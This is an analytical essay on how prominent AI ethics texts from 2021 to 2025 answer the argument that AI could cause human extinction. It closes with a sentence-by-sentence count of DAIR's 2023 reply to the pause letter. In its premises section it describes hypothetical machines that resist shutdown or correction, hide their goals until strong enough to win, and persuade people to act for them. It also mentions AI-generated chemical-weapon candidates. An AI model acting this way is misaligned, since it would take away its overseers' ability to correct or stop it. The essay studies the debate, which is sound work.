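# How prominent AI ethics texts of 2021 to 2025 treat claims that AI could cause human extinction

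## The extinction argument and the texts that respond to it

AI ethics and AI safety are neighbouring fields that study the harm artificial intelligence (AI) does or could do. People in AI ethics work mostly on systems already in use, studying their biases, their role in surveillance, the working conditions behind them and the power they concentrate in a few companies. People in AI safety work mostly on keeping very capable systems under human control, and many of them think that failure could end in human extinction. In the spring of 2023, hundreds of researchers and company heads publicly endorsed that concern. Several of the best-known writers in AI ethics rejected it in an open statement, a journal paper, a trade book and many essays and interviews. AI safety writers complain that these critics attack the people who hold the idea without addressing the reasoning behind it.

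### The premises

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, gives it in a form short enough to check. Olle Häggström is a Swedish mathematician who has taken a growing interest in AI over the past 10 to 15 years. He is open about where he stands: he has tried to work in both fields, but his heart is mostly in AI safety. So this is a supporter's version. Slightly reworded, it goes:

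- (1a) It is possible to build a machine vastly better than any human at the kinds of thinking that matter for taking over the world.
- (1b) People could manage this fairly soon.
- (2) Unless the builders make sure that the machine's goals fit human values closely, it may end up with very different goals and put those ahead of human welfare.

Häggström argues that anyone who accepts all three premises should also accept that building ever more capable AI without solving the problem in (2) risks a conflict between people and a far cleverer machine, and possibly the end of humanity. To refute this, a critic has to show that one of the premises is false or badly supported, or that the risk of extinction doesn't follow from them. Showing that people will probably survive isn't enough, because Häggström concludes only that there is a risk.

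Häggström's case for (1a) starts from evolution. Natural selection produced the human brain through a slow, crude search, and it would be strange if it had found the best possible design. Engineers can copy this method and also use the brain as a template. He states the two assumptions this argument needs, that nothing supernatural happens in the brain and that intelligence is fundamentally information processing. He finds it extremely speculative to reject the second on the grounds that only living things can be intelligent.

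Häggström treats premise (1b), which is a forecast, as the more delicate question. In 2020 the analyst Ajeya Cotra compared trends in computing with estimates of how much computation brains perform, and put the median date for AI this powerful about three decades away, with a very wide spread. By 2024, Häggström reports, people in and around the leading AI companies often gave estimates of less than ten years. He gives special weight to the point at which AI systems can do AI research as well as people can, because progress might then become orders of magnitude faster. He admits uncertainty about nearly all of this, and claims only that it is reckless to treat the uncertainty as a reason to assume the date is far off. A reader can consistently accept (1a) and reject (1b), and would then see the danger as possible but not urgent.

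Two theses from work by Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom support premise (2). Both rest on the distinction between a final goal, which an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, which it wants as a step towards something else.

The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence. The stock example is a machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Nothing about that goal is unintelligent, so nobody can count on the machine to drop it as it gets smarter. Häggström adds that only a tiny share of all possible goals put human welfare first, so builders who don't take great care are likely to end up with one of the others. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have objected that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies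 that they confuse facts with values, because a machine could understand what humans think is wrong and not care. Whether his reply succeeds depends on whether there are moral truths that would motivate any intelligent being that understood them, and philosophers disagree about that.

The instrumental convergence thesis is that most final goals lead to the same intermediate goals. A machine can't make paperclips or cure diseases while it is switched off, so with either goal it has a reason to stay on. The same logic gives it reasons to gather resources, improve itself and stop people from changing its final goal. It may also have a reason to hide that goal until it is strong enough to win, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn".

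Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give a longer version of these three premises in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical paper that also reconstructs the critics' arguments. In their version, people find it hard to specify what they want, like King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. The machine develops the usual instrumental goals. It improves its own intelligence, which helps it to improve itself further, and soon outstrips people. They notice that it isn't doing what they meant and try to correct it or shut it down, but it resists and is by then clever enough to succeed. Häggström covers most of that last struggle in (1a), where he speaks of abilities relevant to taking over the world. A common objection to (1a) is that a program that only produces text can't do much in the physical world. He replies that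 it could persuade people to act for it.

Swoboda and colleagues also describe a second route to extinction, through accident or misuse, such as somebody using AI to design a pathogen. They cite a 2022 experiment in which an AI system built to find medicines generated thousands of candidate chemical weapons. This route does not require a machine with goals of its own, and Häggström's premises do not cover it. An author who dismisses the idea of scheming machines has therefore not addressed misuse.

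### Three terms

Writers on both sides often put the argument in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a proposed system able to do most intellectual tasks, but the term has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter, which Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* reproduces, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Swoboda and colleagues define it as systems that do well across a wide range of tasks, much as humans do. A system could meet only one of these definitions, since the first is about economic output and the second is about breadth. Häggström's premises don't use the term. A critic who shows that AGI is a muddled notion weakens many statements of the argument, but still has to deal with (1a), which is vague about which abilities matter for taking power.

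"Existential risk" is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a dictatorship that never ends. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in the AI debate the phrase nearly always means extinction. But *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) notes that people in AI ethics also use "existential" for threats to the existence of particular persons or communities. Two people can therefore agree that AI poses an existential risk but mean different things by it.

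Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Its supporters reason that a vast number of people may yet live, so anything that affects whether they will exist matters enormously. Many AI safety researchers came to the field through longtermism or through effective altruism, the movement from which it grew, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their resources. Häggström used to make the longtermist case himself and still thinks it valid. He has grown less keen on using it in public debate because he considers it a detour, since the people at risk include everyone now alive if the premises hold. He is right that none of the three premises mentions future generations, so a reader who rejects longtermism must still answer the whole argument.

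### Two fields and the people who work in both

Häggström describes AI ethics and AI safety as differing mostly in emphasis. He lists bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and AI's energy use under ethics, and what happens once AI can rival humanity for control under safety.

Bristow and colleagues dislike the labels. Reserving "safety" for extinction suggests that a biased system used by the police isn't a safety issue for the people it harms, and it is odd to call only one side "ethics" because longtermism is itself a position in moral philosophy. They think the picture of two camps is largely a caricature, but they do find real disagreement, mainly about how likely it is that people will build AI agents they can't control. People in AI safety generally expect this to become possible if the technology keeps developing, while people in AI ethics generally put the chance near zero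 for the foreseeable future. If this is the main disagreement, a debate about premises (1a) and (1b) would address it directly. Bristow and colleagues also see a lot of agreement on practical matters, since neither group trusts the companies to police themselves and both support many of the same regulations.

Many people do both kinds of work. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keyword. Fewer than a tenth of the papers had keywords from both lists. But of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% counted as mixed. (That is a low bar, since a single keyword from the other list is enough.)

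Roytburg and Miller emphasize a different figure, that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field, and they call this a schism. Their breakdown suggests how this figure could be consistent with so many mixed authors. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations are with other ethics researchers. Those two rates combine to 83.1% if the count excludes every collaboration that involves a mixed author. If they calculated it this way, the figure shows a schism among the specialists, who are about half of the repeat authors, but doesn't measure collaboration by the mixed authors who make up the other half.

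### The authors and their texts

Six people wrote most of the texts discussed here. Emily M. Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studied algorithmic bias and co-led Google's Ethical AI team until Google dismissed her in December 2020. According to her biography on DAIR's website, Google dismissed her because she complained about discrimination at work. SiliconANGLE's *AI researcher Timnit Gebru launches Distributed AI Research Institute* (2021) reports that the dismissal came after managers asked her to retract a paper on the dangers of large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots.

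A year later Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on communities. Foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, fund it so that it can stay independent of technology companies. In DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), she complained that people had raised AI "to a superhuman level" and so come to believe they couldn't control it. She said this well over a year before the public quarrel about extinction, so her distrust of such talk didn't come from that quarrel.

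Alex Hanna, a sociologist, is DAIR's director of research and, according to Communications of the ACM, another former member of the Google team. Margaret Mitchell oversaw ethical AI research at Google and had moved to the AI company Hugging Face by the time Reuters published *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She is easy to confuse with Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who also doubts the extinction argument and appears in several of the same debates. Angelina McMillan-Major is a linguist. Émile P. Torres is a philosopher and historian who works on global catastrophes, a field much closer to the study of existential risk than the others' fields.

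The main texts, with the two public appeals that some of them answer, are these:

- March 2021: *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a conference paper by Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell (who signed as "Shmitchell"). It is about the costs and harms of ever larger language models, and extinction is not among its subjects.
- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Häggström dates it March 22, and DAIR (2023) March 28. The four Stochastic Parrots authors replied on DAIR's website on March 31.
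- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction.
- April 2024: Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL, in the journal *First Monday*. They coined the acronym in 2023 for seven movements, longtermism among them, that they treat as one bundle. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents the paper as an answer to the question of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.
- May 2025: *The AI Con*, a book for general readers by Bender and Hanna.

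In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories say that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed when it came out, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to its short preamble, the statement is meant to open up discussion and show how many experts take the danger seriously.

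Neither the sentence nor the preamble contains a premise or explains why such machines are possible, when they might come or why their goals would differ from ours. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) doesn't supply the reasoning either. It adds that present harms need attention too, compares the moment with the early years of the atomic bomb, and describes at length the credentials of the signatories, who include Turing Award winners, textbook authors and the two most cited computer scientists. In effect, the Center asked the public to believe the signatories because of who they were, so it is unsurprising if critics then asked who they were and what they stood to gain.

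Critics who wanted an argument to answer had to turn to earlier books. Bostrom had published his argument in *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Stuart Russell, one of the signatories, had followed with his own in *Human Compatible* in 2019.

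## The complaint, and how to test a text against it

Häggström puts the complaint more carefully than most people who make it. After setting out his three premises, he says that AI ethicists who reject the risk should explain what is wrong with the case for it. He writes that they "rarely provide such explanations" and that when they do, their counterarguments "tend to disintegrate upon closer inspection". He infers that they have no strong arguments, because they would presumably use them if they did.

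His evidence is thin. His typical example is a panel debate he had in October 2023 with Virginia Dignum, a well-known AI ethicist, and he doesn't count or compare texts. He also passes over the ordinary explanation that people seldom bother to refute ideas they find silly. Most astronomers have never written a rebuttal of astrology, and nobody concludes from this that they couldn't. This explanation is weaker for critics who have written whole papers and chapters about extinction, since they thought the subject worth their time.

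Häggström decides that the critics' reasons can't account for their view, so he looks for psychological causes. He warns that this is the most speculative part of his essay. He first suggests that the view may come from a habit among AI ethicists, who often open a talk by joking that Terminator scenarios are out of scope. They may do this only to seem sober, but a speaker who repeats the joke often enough may come to believe that AI safety is silly. He sees the same pattern in Melanie Mitchell's remark, in a public debate in June 2023, that the risk is "just science fiction".

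Second, he suggests a political reason. He thinks many AI ethicists, including Gebru and Torres, lean towards identity politics and see social problems as conflicts between privileged and marginalized groups. A catastrophe that kills everyone equally doesn't fit that view, so they may accept even weak evidence against the possibility of one. Third, he suggests that AI safety researchers, his own side, have leaned on longtermism, and that their talk of people living millions of years from now may have made the danger sound remote.

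Häggström's suggestion about politics is an ideology claim, and AI safety writers object when critics make such claims about them. In his defence, he argues for the premises before turning to psychology. But he has little evidence for the suggestion beyond a general book on identity politics and a colleague's report that a few AI professionals think it would be fairer if everyone died together. Many people with the politics he describes worry about nuclear war, which wouldn't spare the privileged either.

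Bristow and colleagues record a blunter version of the complaint, in which AI safety people say that critics use pejoratives in place of full arguments. The examples include "fearmongering", "fetish", pseudo-religion and "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have. They also record the critics' reply that AI safety people don't describe how AI would cause extinction, and that they put probabilities on catastrophes without evidence. Bristow and colleagues present both accusations as part of a stereotype that they want to debunk.

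Effective altruists often call the missing kind of criticism "object-level", meaning that it concerns the risk itself. A text meets this standard if it argues that AGI is very unlikely this century, or that the risk is real but nobody can reduce it, but not if it only says that people who worry about AI are biased, all alike, or in careers that suit them suspiciously well. Some would also accept an argument that a different, named problem is more urgent. This version of the test is lenient, because AI ethics writers often name more urgent problems and can do so without mentioning any premise of the argument that AI could cause extinction.

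Swoboda and colleagues observe that academics have argued for existential risk in books and papers as well as in public, while the criticism appears mostly in opinion pieces, interviews, blogs and social media. They know of hardly any scholarly work that develops the opposing position rigorously, and they name Müller and Cannon's paper on the orthogonality thesis as an exception. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. If Swoboda and colleagues are right, part of the complaint has an innocent explanation, since a newspaper column has little room to state premises.

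The observation is already becoming outdated. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk for the journal *AI and Ethics*, and criticized many of them for unsupported growth forecasts and for describing machines as if they were people. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), which calls AGI an illusion that distorts digital governance, appeared in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. Bareis and colleagues also cite an earlier review which found that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate about existential risk in general, so the critics are not the only ones publishing outside journals.

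### Three claims in one

The complaint runs together three claims, and a text can bear out one of them without the others:

1. The author gives the premises little room.
2. The author gives most of the room to motives, in a broad sense that includes ideology and hype.
3. The author's dismissal of the risk rests on those claims about people.

A reader can check the first two by counting. Counting doesn't work for the third, because an author may write forty pages about billionaires and still base the dismissal on one paragraph about computer science. The reader can instead cross out every sentence about motives, ideology and hype, and see whether the author still has grounds for dismissing the risk.

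Bender wrote a thread of some 25 posts on Mastodon about a Reuters report of November 22, 2023, that researchers at OpenAI had warned its board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Some of the posts harshly criticize cultists, billionaires and marketing. If those were removed, she would still be pointing out that Reuters hadn't verified the discovery and that a pocket calculator does school arithmetic more reliably than the new system, and saying that AGI doesn't exist and that anyone who claims otherwise has to prove it. These grounds are brief, and people in AI safety could accept most of them, because they are worried about machines that don't exist yet. But they are grounds, so the third claim is false of this thread even if the first is true.

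### Sorting the sentences

Ten labels cover nearly everything these authors write about extinction. Two of them, present harms and remedies, don't bear directly on the complaint, but a count without them would make it look as if people in AI ethics wrote only about their opponents.

Most of the examples below come from Bender's thread. Two come from Bender and Hanna (2026), *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast. The episode is about a panel on extinction that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted. The example of a premise argument is from *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay by Blake Richards and three co-authors.

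| Label | What the author does in the sentence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Premise argument | Gives a reason to doubt a premise, or the step from the premises to extinction | The Noema authors argue that even a superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints before it could wipe people out |
| Bare denial | Calls the risk imaginary or hypothetical and gives no reason | Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström quotes, calls it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" |
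| Concept objection | Argues that a term the argument needs is undefined or unsound | Hanna tells Bender and Hanna's listeners that quantifying intelligence is already problematic |
| Value objection | Rejects the moral view said to lie behind the concern | Nathalie Maréchal, Bender and Hanna's guest, mocks the claim to represent "billions of people who've never been born yet" |
| Motive claim | Says what people gain by raising the risk | Bender writes that philosophers get to feel important by putting silly ideas into fancy words |
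| Ideology claim | Describes the movement or history from which the concern comes | Bender places OpenAI deep within the TESCREAL "cult" |
| Hype claim | Says that talk of extinction inflates what AI systems can do | Bender writes that if software could take over the world, "it must be something amazing" |
| Distraction claim | Says that talk of extinction draws attention or money from present harms | Bender asks journalists not to "get distracted" by it |
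| Present harms | Describes harm that AI systems or companies do now | Bender asks whose data companies are stealing and whose labour they exploit |
| Remedies | Proposes something to do about those harms | Bender asks journalists to hold companies and governments accountable |

The labels apply to single sentences, because an author often does several of these things in one paragraph. A sentence can have two labels, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. The title of Bender's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023), an essay in *Scientific American*, contains two sentences. The first is about present harms. The second is too, because "that" refers back to the harm, and it also contains a hype claim. Bender asks readers to focus on one subject over the other but doesn't say that one takes attention from the other, so the second sentence isn't quite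 a distraction claim.

A sentence counts as a premise argument only if the author states a reason or cites a work that does. The reason doesn't have to be good. This rule affects the results more than the others, and it puts people giving short interviews at a disadvantage. Melanie Mitchell, as quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, told *El País* in 2024 that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to our values. She rejects premise (2), which is more informative than calling the whole idea science fiction. But she gives no reason in the quoted words, so they count as a bare denial.

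*Why They Disagree* (2025) uses a more generous method. It reconstructs each side's reasoning as numbered premises and marks each one as explicit or implicit. The investor Marc Andreessen's argument that fears of a superintelligence destroying humanity are unfounded speculation is reconstructed as nine premises, only three of them explicit. Filling in the gaps is a good way to find the best version of an argument. It would be a mistake when testing the complaint, because the complaint is about what critics actually wrote, and the reader would be crediting them with reasons they didn't give.

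Some sentences are hard to classify under any rule. Suppose a critic writes only that AGI has no definition. That is roughly true, but Häggström's premises don't use the term, and disagreement about what to call something doesn't make it harmless. So the sentence is only a concept objection.

Now suppose she adds that nobody can forecast the arrival of something nobody can define. This is a reason to doubt premise (1b), at least as supported by forecasts about AGI, so it counts as a premise argument. She could also attack (1a) by saying that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so it makes no sense to call a machine vastly more intelligent than a person. Häggström could answer that his argument only requires the machine to be better at particular things, such as persuasion and planning.

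Milton Mueller's objection to the concept of AGI is only one part of his case, so classifying the whole case as "AGI is undefined" would leave out his other objections. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) lists the three fallacies he finds in the extinction argument. The first is the concept of general intelligence in machines. The second is attributing humanlike goals and a drive for self-preservation to machines, so here he is objecting to premise (2). The third is a mistaken belief in the power of superior calculation, which bears on (1a).

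### Arguments about where a belief comes from

AI safety writers often treat claims about motive and ideology as inherently irrelevant. Sometimes they are. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Wind turbine makers profit from the belief that the climate is warming, but the belief is still true. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms" because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. That may be so, but a company's profits have no bearing on whether a machine could resist being switched off.

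When someone asks the public to take their word for something, their interests and sincerity are part of the evidence. The people who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement were asking for this kind of trust, so it was fair to ask about them. Goudarzi asks why the people who create this technology keep releasing and improving it if it frightens them so much. That is a good question for the company heads who signed, but a weaker one for Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. The question also doesn't weaken an argument that readers can check for themselves.

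The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, draws the line in about the same place in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He observes that people who give safety warnings are often attacked for their character and motives, and that good procedures filter out such an attack "unless it bears on the credibility of the advice". His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before the launch in 1986, engineers at the contractor Thiokol argued for hours that the cold would make the seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA officials said they were appalled by this advice, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. The engineers were unusually credible because they had designed the part they were worried about. Price admits that nobody is in quite the same position with AGI.

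The origin of a belief also matters in what philosophers call a debunking argument, which aims to show that people would hold the belief whether or not it was true. Someone who reads the time off a stopped clock may be right, but loses his reason for thinking so once he learns that the clock has stopped. In the podcast, Bender suggests something similar about Sanders when she guesses that he gave in to the "siren call" of being the hero who saves humanity. If that alone explained his belief in the danger, he would hold it whatever the evidence.

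A critic who makes such an argument has to show that evidence plays little part in the belief. Häggström's account of the forecasts suggests that it plays some part, because people shortened their estimates as AI systems got better. Even a successful debunking argument only removes the support that a claim gets from the fact that people believe it. Somebody who distrusts Sanders can still read Bostrom. Häggström's own suggestions about habit and politics are also debunking arguments, aimed at the critics, and would show at most that the critics' disbelief isn't evidence against the risk.

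Critics sometimes use the origins of an argument to judge whom to trust rather than whether the argument is sound. According to Häggström, Torres argued on a podcast in 2024 that the AI safety movement shares its roots with accelerationism, the view that the main danger lies in slowing AI down. Torres concluded that even safety advocates who now want a slowdown would join the race towards superintelligence as soon as they thought they could control it. Häggström calls Gebru and Torres's history-writing "grievance archaeology", but he concedes that the heads of the three leading AI companies endorse safety and race ahead anyway. If Torres is right, that would be a good reason to be careful about allies, but it wouldn't affect the premises of the argument that AI could cause extinction.

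### What the critics can reply

Some critics say they don't owe anyone a refutation. Bender writes that the burden of proof lies with those who make extraordinary claims, and that they should bring extraordinary evidence that has passed peer review. She is answering anyone who might ask her to prove that AGI doesn't exist, and her examples are claims that software is slightly conscious or can learn and comprehend. A 2023 essay in Gizmodo applies the same principle to extinction. Its author looked at the eight kinds of risk on the Center for AI Safety's website and couldn't see how any of them except weapons would lead to the end of the species. The author says the burden of spelling it out "is on those who claim it". The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* likewise objects that people present AGI as the next big step with little proof beyond speculation. Andreessen, who is outside AI ethics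 and wants AI development to go faster, also demands proof.

This is a fair answer to a bare warning such as the Center's. It is less satisfying against Häggström or Bostrom, who have tried to meet the burden of proof by publishing their premises and reasons. A critic may well find their case too weak, but then she can say where it is weak. The burden of proof justifies being unconvinced, but calling the idea "unscientific nonsense", as Bender does, is a further claim that needs its own support.

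Price thinks the burden lies mostly on the critics, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. In the simplest case, a precaution that costs C and fully prevents a loss L is worth taking if the probability of the loss is greater than C/L, and this threshold falls as L grows. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the actual risk at around one in 100. For AI, Price suggests that the acceptable risk should be no higher than in commercial aviation, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. A critic would therefore have to be almost certain that extinction won't happen, rather than just think it unlikely, and Price doubts that the dismissive critics have asked themselves how they could be that sure.

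But anyone could then demand anything by inventing a big enough disaster, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. Price grants the point in general but says it doesn't apply to AI, where the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. Bender would be unlikely to accept this, since she disputes the judgement of the people who claim those probabilities. On this point the argument depends on testimony, so who is speaking becomes relevant again.

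Evidence on whether AI could cause human extinction is also hard to gather safely. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that people shouldn't test this hypothesis directly unless they are already confident that it is false. Even indirect evidence typically requires building powerful AI, which adds to the risk if there is one. The paper therefore recommends theoretical models. The danger of testing is a good excuse for lacking evidence, but a sceptic can still reasonably remain unconvinced. Bareis and colleagues agree that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, and conclude that scholars should examine how plausible the assumptions are.

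The other reply is that the critics were writing about something else. A study of how companies use talk of extinction to influence regulators can be right whether or not the risk is real, just as a historian can describe who profited from the nuclear arms race without estimating the chance of nuclear war. Some would add that the demand to argue about the risk itself is loaded, because it requires critics to divide the future into separate risks and put a number on each, and this way of thinking is part of what they reject.

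This is a good defence for an author who makes no claim about the risk itself. It fails once she tells people to stop working on extinction risk or stop talking about it. Häggström says that efforts to silence AI safety are misguided if the risk is real. The author's advice therefore depends on the risk being negligible or the work being useless, and she needs to argue for one or the other. To judge whether an author should have addressed the premises, a reader can look at what she asks people to do.

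### The limits of counting

Most of these texts are included because AI safety writers complained about them, and those writers had no reason to complain about texts that dealt patiently with the premises. A count therefore can't show how AI ethics as a field treats extinction. Finding a fair number of arguments about the premises even in these texts would be strong evidence against the complaint, but finding hardly any would support it only weakly, because texts selected this way are likely to lack such arguments.

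The share of words or sentences doesn't measure the weight of an argument either. One sentence that proved (1a) false would matter more than a whole chapter on who funds AI safety. The sorting also takes judgement. Bareis and colleagues had at least two of their three reviewers read every paper in their sample. Two readers of Bender's thread would probably disagree about a few labels, so small differences between texts mean little.

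## The pause letter and the 2023 DAIR statement, sentence by sentence

The statement that Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell published on DAIR's website has 20 sentences in its body, few enough for a reader to classify them all. They were replying to the pause letter, and it would be unfair to expect them to refute an argument the letter didn't make, so this section covers the letter first.

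### What the letter argues and what it only asks

In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute calls on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It says the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the labs won't agree. Labs and outside experts should use the time to develop safety protocols that make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The Institute also wants dedicated regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic media, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It says it doesn't want to pause AI development in general. By May 5, 2023, 27,565 people had signed the letter.

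Most of that is ordinary technology policy. The Institute justifies it mainly by asking whether people should let machines spread propaganda on a huge scale, whether they should automate every job, whether they should build nonhuman minds that could one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether they should risk losing control of civilization. The last two questions come closest to raising extinction, but the word never appears, and "existential" appears only in the titles of two works in the notes.

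The letter offers little support for Häggström's premises. On (1b), that people could soon build a machine able to take over, the Institute states that AI systems are "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". It cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper about early experiments with the same model. Both are evidence about a system that already existed, and readers have to infer for themselves that a vastly superior machine could soon follow. The letter contains no argument for (1a), that such a machine is possible at all. On (2), that its goals may not fit ours, the Institute says only that nobody can "understand, predict, or reliably control" the new systems. If true, that would make it hard to give them the right goals, but it isn't a reason to expect wrong ones. Readers who want the reasoning have to turn to the twelve works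 listed in a note, which include Bostrom's and Russell's books.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on the same day as the DAIR statement, state that no natural law or technical barrier rules out systems that match the best humans at almost any task. The Institute therefore assumes that such systems are possible and will arrive sooner than many people expected, though it admits that it may be wrong. But the absence of a natural law supports only (1a), since plenty of physically possible things are centuries away. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that the letter treats "a lot of questionable ideas as a given", and she was right about the premises.

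The note with the twelve works also helps explain why these particular critics replied. Its first entry is their own paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which the Institute cites as research showing that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* does describe serious risks, but it attributes them to systems that don't understand language at all, so the critics had good reason to object. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the same note cites, also objected. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, she said that AI can worsen dangers such as climate change without reaching human-level intelligence.

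### The reply, paragraph by paragraph

DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* opens with a two-sentence summary, followed by six paragraphs. The summary says that the harms of "so-called AI" are real and present and result from the actions of people and corporations, and that regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

The DAIR statement opens with a one-sentence paragraph about the letter. The four critics only report what happened, apart from mentioning that Elon Musk, one of the signatories, is among the world's richest men.

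Most of the criticism in DAIR (2023) is in the three sentences of its second paragraph. In the first, the four agree with several of the Institute's recommendations, such as watermarking, but complain that "fearmongering and AI hype" steer the discussion towards the risks of "imagined" digital minds. That sentence contains a remedy, a hype claim, a distraction claim and a bare denial. In the second, they call the risks "hypothetical" and describe them as the focus of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism" that ignores actual harms. This adds another bare denial, an ideology claim and a brief value objection. In the third, they list the harms they think the letter leaves out: exploited workers and stolen data, synthetic media that spreads oppression and pollutes public information, and power concentrated in a few hands.

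The DAIR statement says the pause letter addresses "none" of these harms, which is an overstatement. The letter doesn't address the harms involving workers and data. But the first of its four questions is about machine-made propaganda, and watermarking, which the statement has just praised, is meant to help with that. On power, the letter says decisions about AI must not go to "unelected tech leaders", a phrase the statement later quotes with approval.

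In its third paragraph, the DAIR statement describes the Future of Life Institute as a longtermist organization, broadly aligned with a vision in which people become posthumans, colonize space and create trillions of digital people. It calls it dangerous to "distract ourselves" with a "fantasized" utopia or apocalypse. It then criticizes the letter's language, arguing that inflated claims about what machines can do deceive people into believing there is a sentient being behind the text, so that they trust ChatGPT too much and credit it with agency. The statement holds that the builders should be accountable, not the machines.

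In a footnote to this paragraph, the critics object that eugenics is a real and continuing harm, not a "potentially catastrophic" one. The Institute had used that phrase to describe the effects of technologies that society has paused, and its examples were human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics. The correction is fair, but the Institute was naming eugenics as something that society had been right to stop.

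The fourth paragraph of the DAIR statement is mostly about regulation. It says that readers should always be able to tell when media is synthetic, and that companies should disclose their training data and model designs and be accountable for what their products produce. The statement also opposes letting academics make the decisions, because they are "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". It calls for giving a say to the people most affected: immigrants facing automated border surveillance, women forced to wear specific clothing, workers traumatized by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers who can't pay their bills.

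In its fifth paragraph, the DAIR statement rejects the idea that society must adapt to whatever a few privileged people choose to build. This is a little harsh on the Future of Life Institute, since anyone who asks for a pause must believe that people have a choice. But a pause is a choice about speed, and the statement replies that people can decide more than "how fast to run". It blames the race towards larger systems on the profit motive, and calls for machines that serve people and rules that protect people. Its two-sentence final paragraph asks readers to worry about exploitative companies, not "imaginary" digital minds.

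### The count

| Label | Sentences (of 20) | What the four critics write about |
|---|---|---|
| Premise argument | 0 | |
| Bare denial | 4 | "Imagined", "hypothetical", "fantasized", "imaginary" |
| Concept objection | 0 | |
| Value objection | 1 | Longtermism ignores actual harms |
| Motive claim | 1 | Academics depend on Silicon Valley's money |
| Ideology claim | 2 | Longtermism and the Institute's vision of the future |
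| Hype claim | 3 | Inflated language and its effect on readers |
| Distraction claim | 2 | The discussion drifts towards imagined risks |
| Present harms | 4 | Labour, data theft, synthetic media, power, misplaced trust |
| Remedies | 8 | Transparency, accountability, regulation, a say for those affected |
| No label | 3 | News of the letter, refusal to adapt, the profit motive |

Some sentences have several labels, and a few labels are debatable. The sentence about profit has no label because it explains why companies build larger systems, whereas a motive claim must be about what people gain by warning of extinction. A stricter critic of the statement might still count it as a second motive claim.

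Only the DAIR statement's sentence about inflated language might count as a premise argument, because it cites Stochastic Parrots. But it cites the paper for how such language affects readers, not for any limit on what AI could become. A generous reader could still count it, which would raise the number of premise arguments in the statement from zero to one.

This statement doesn't discuss the premises at all, so the complaint is correct on that point. But it is false that motives, ideology and hype take up most of the statement. They come up in six sentences, which make up about a third of the roughly 700 words, while present harms and remedies come up in eleven sentences, which make up about half. The statement has more sentences on what governments and companies should do than on longtermism, hype and academic funding put together.

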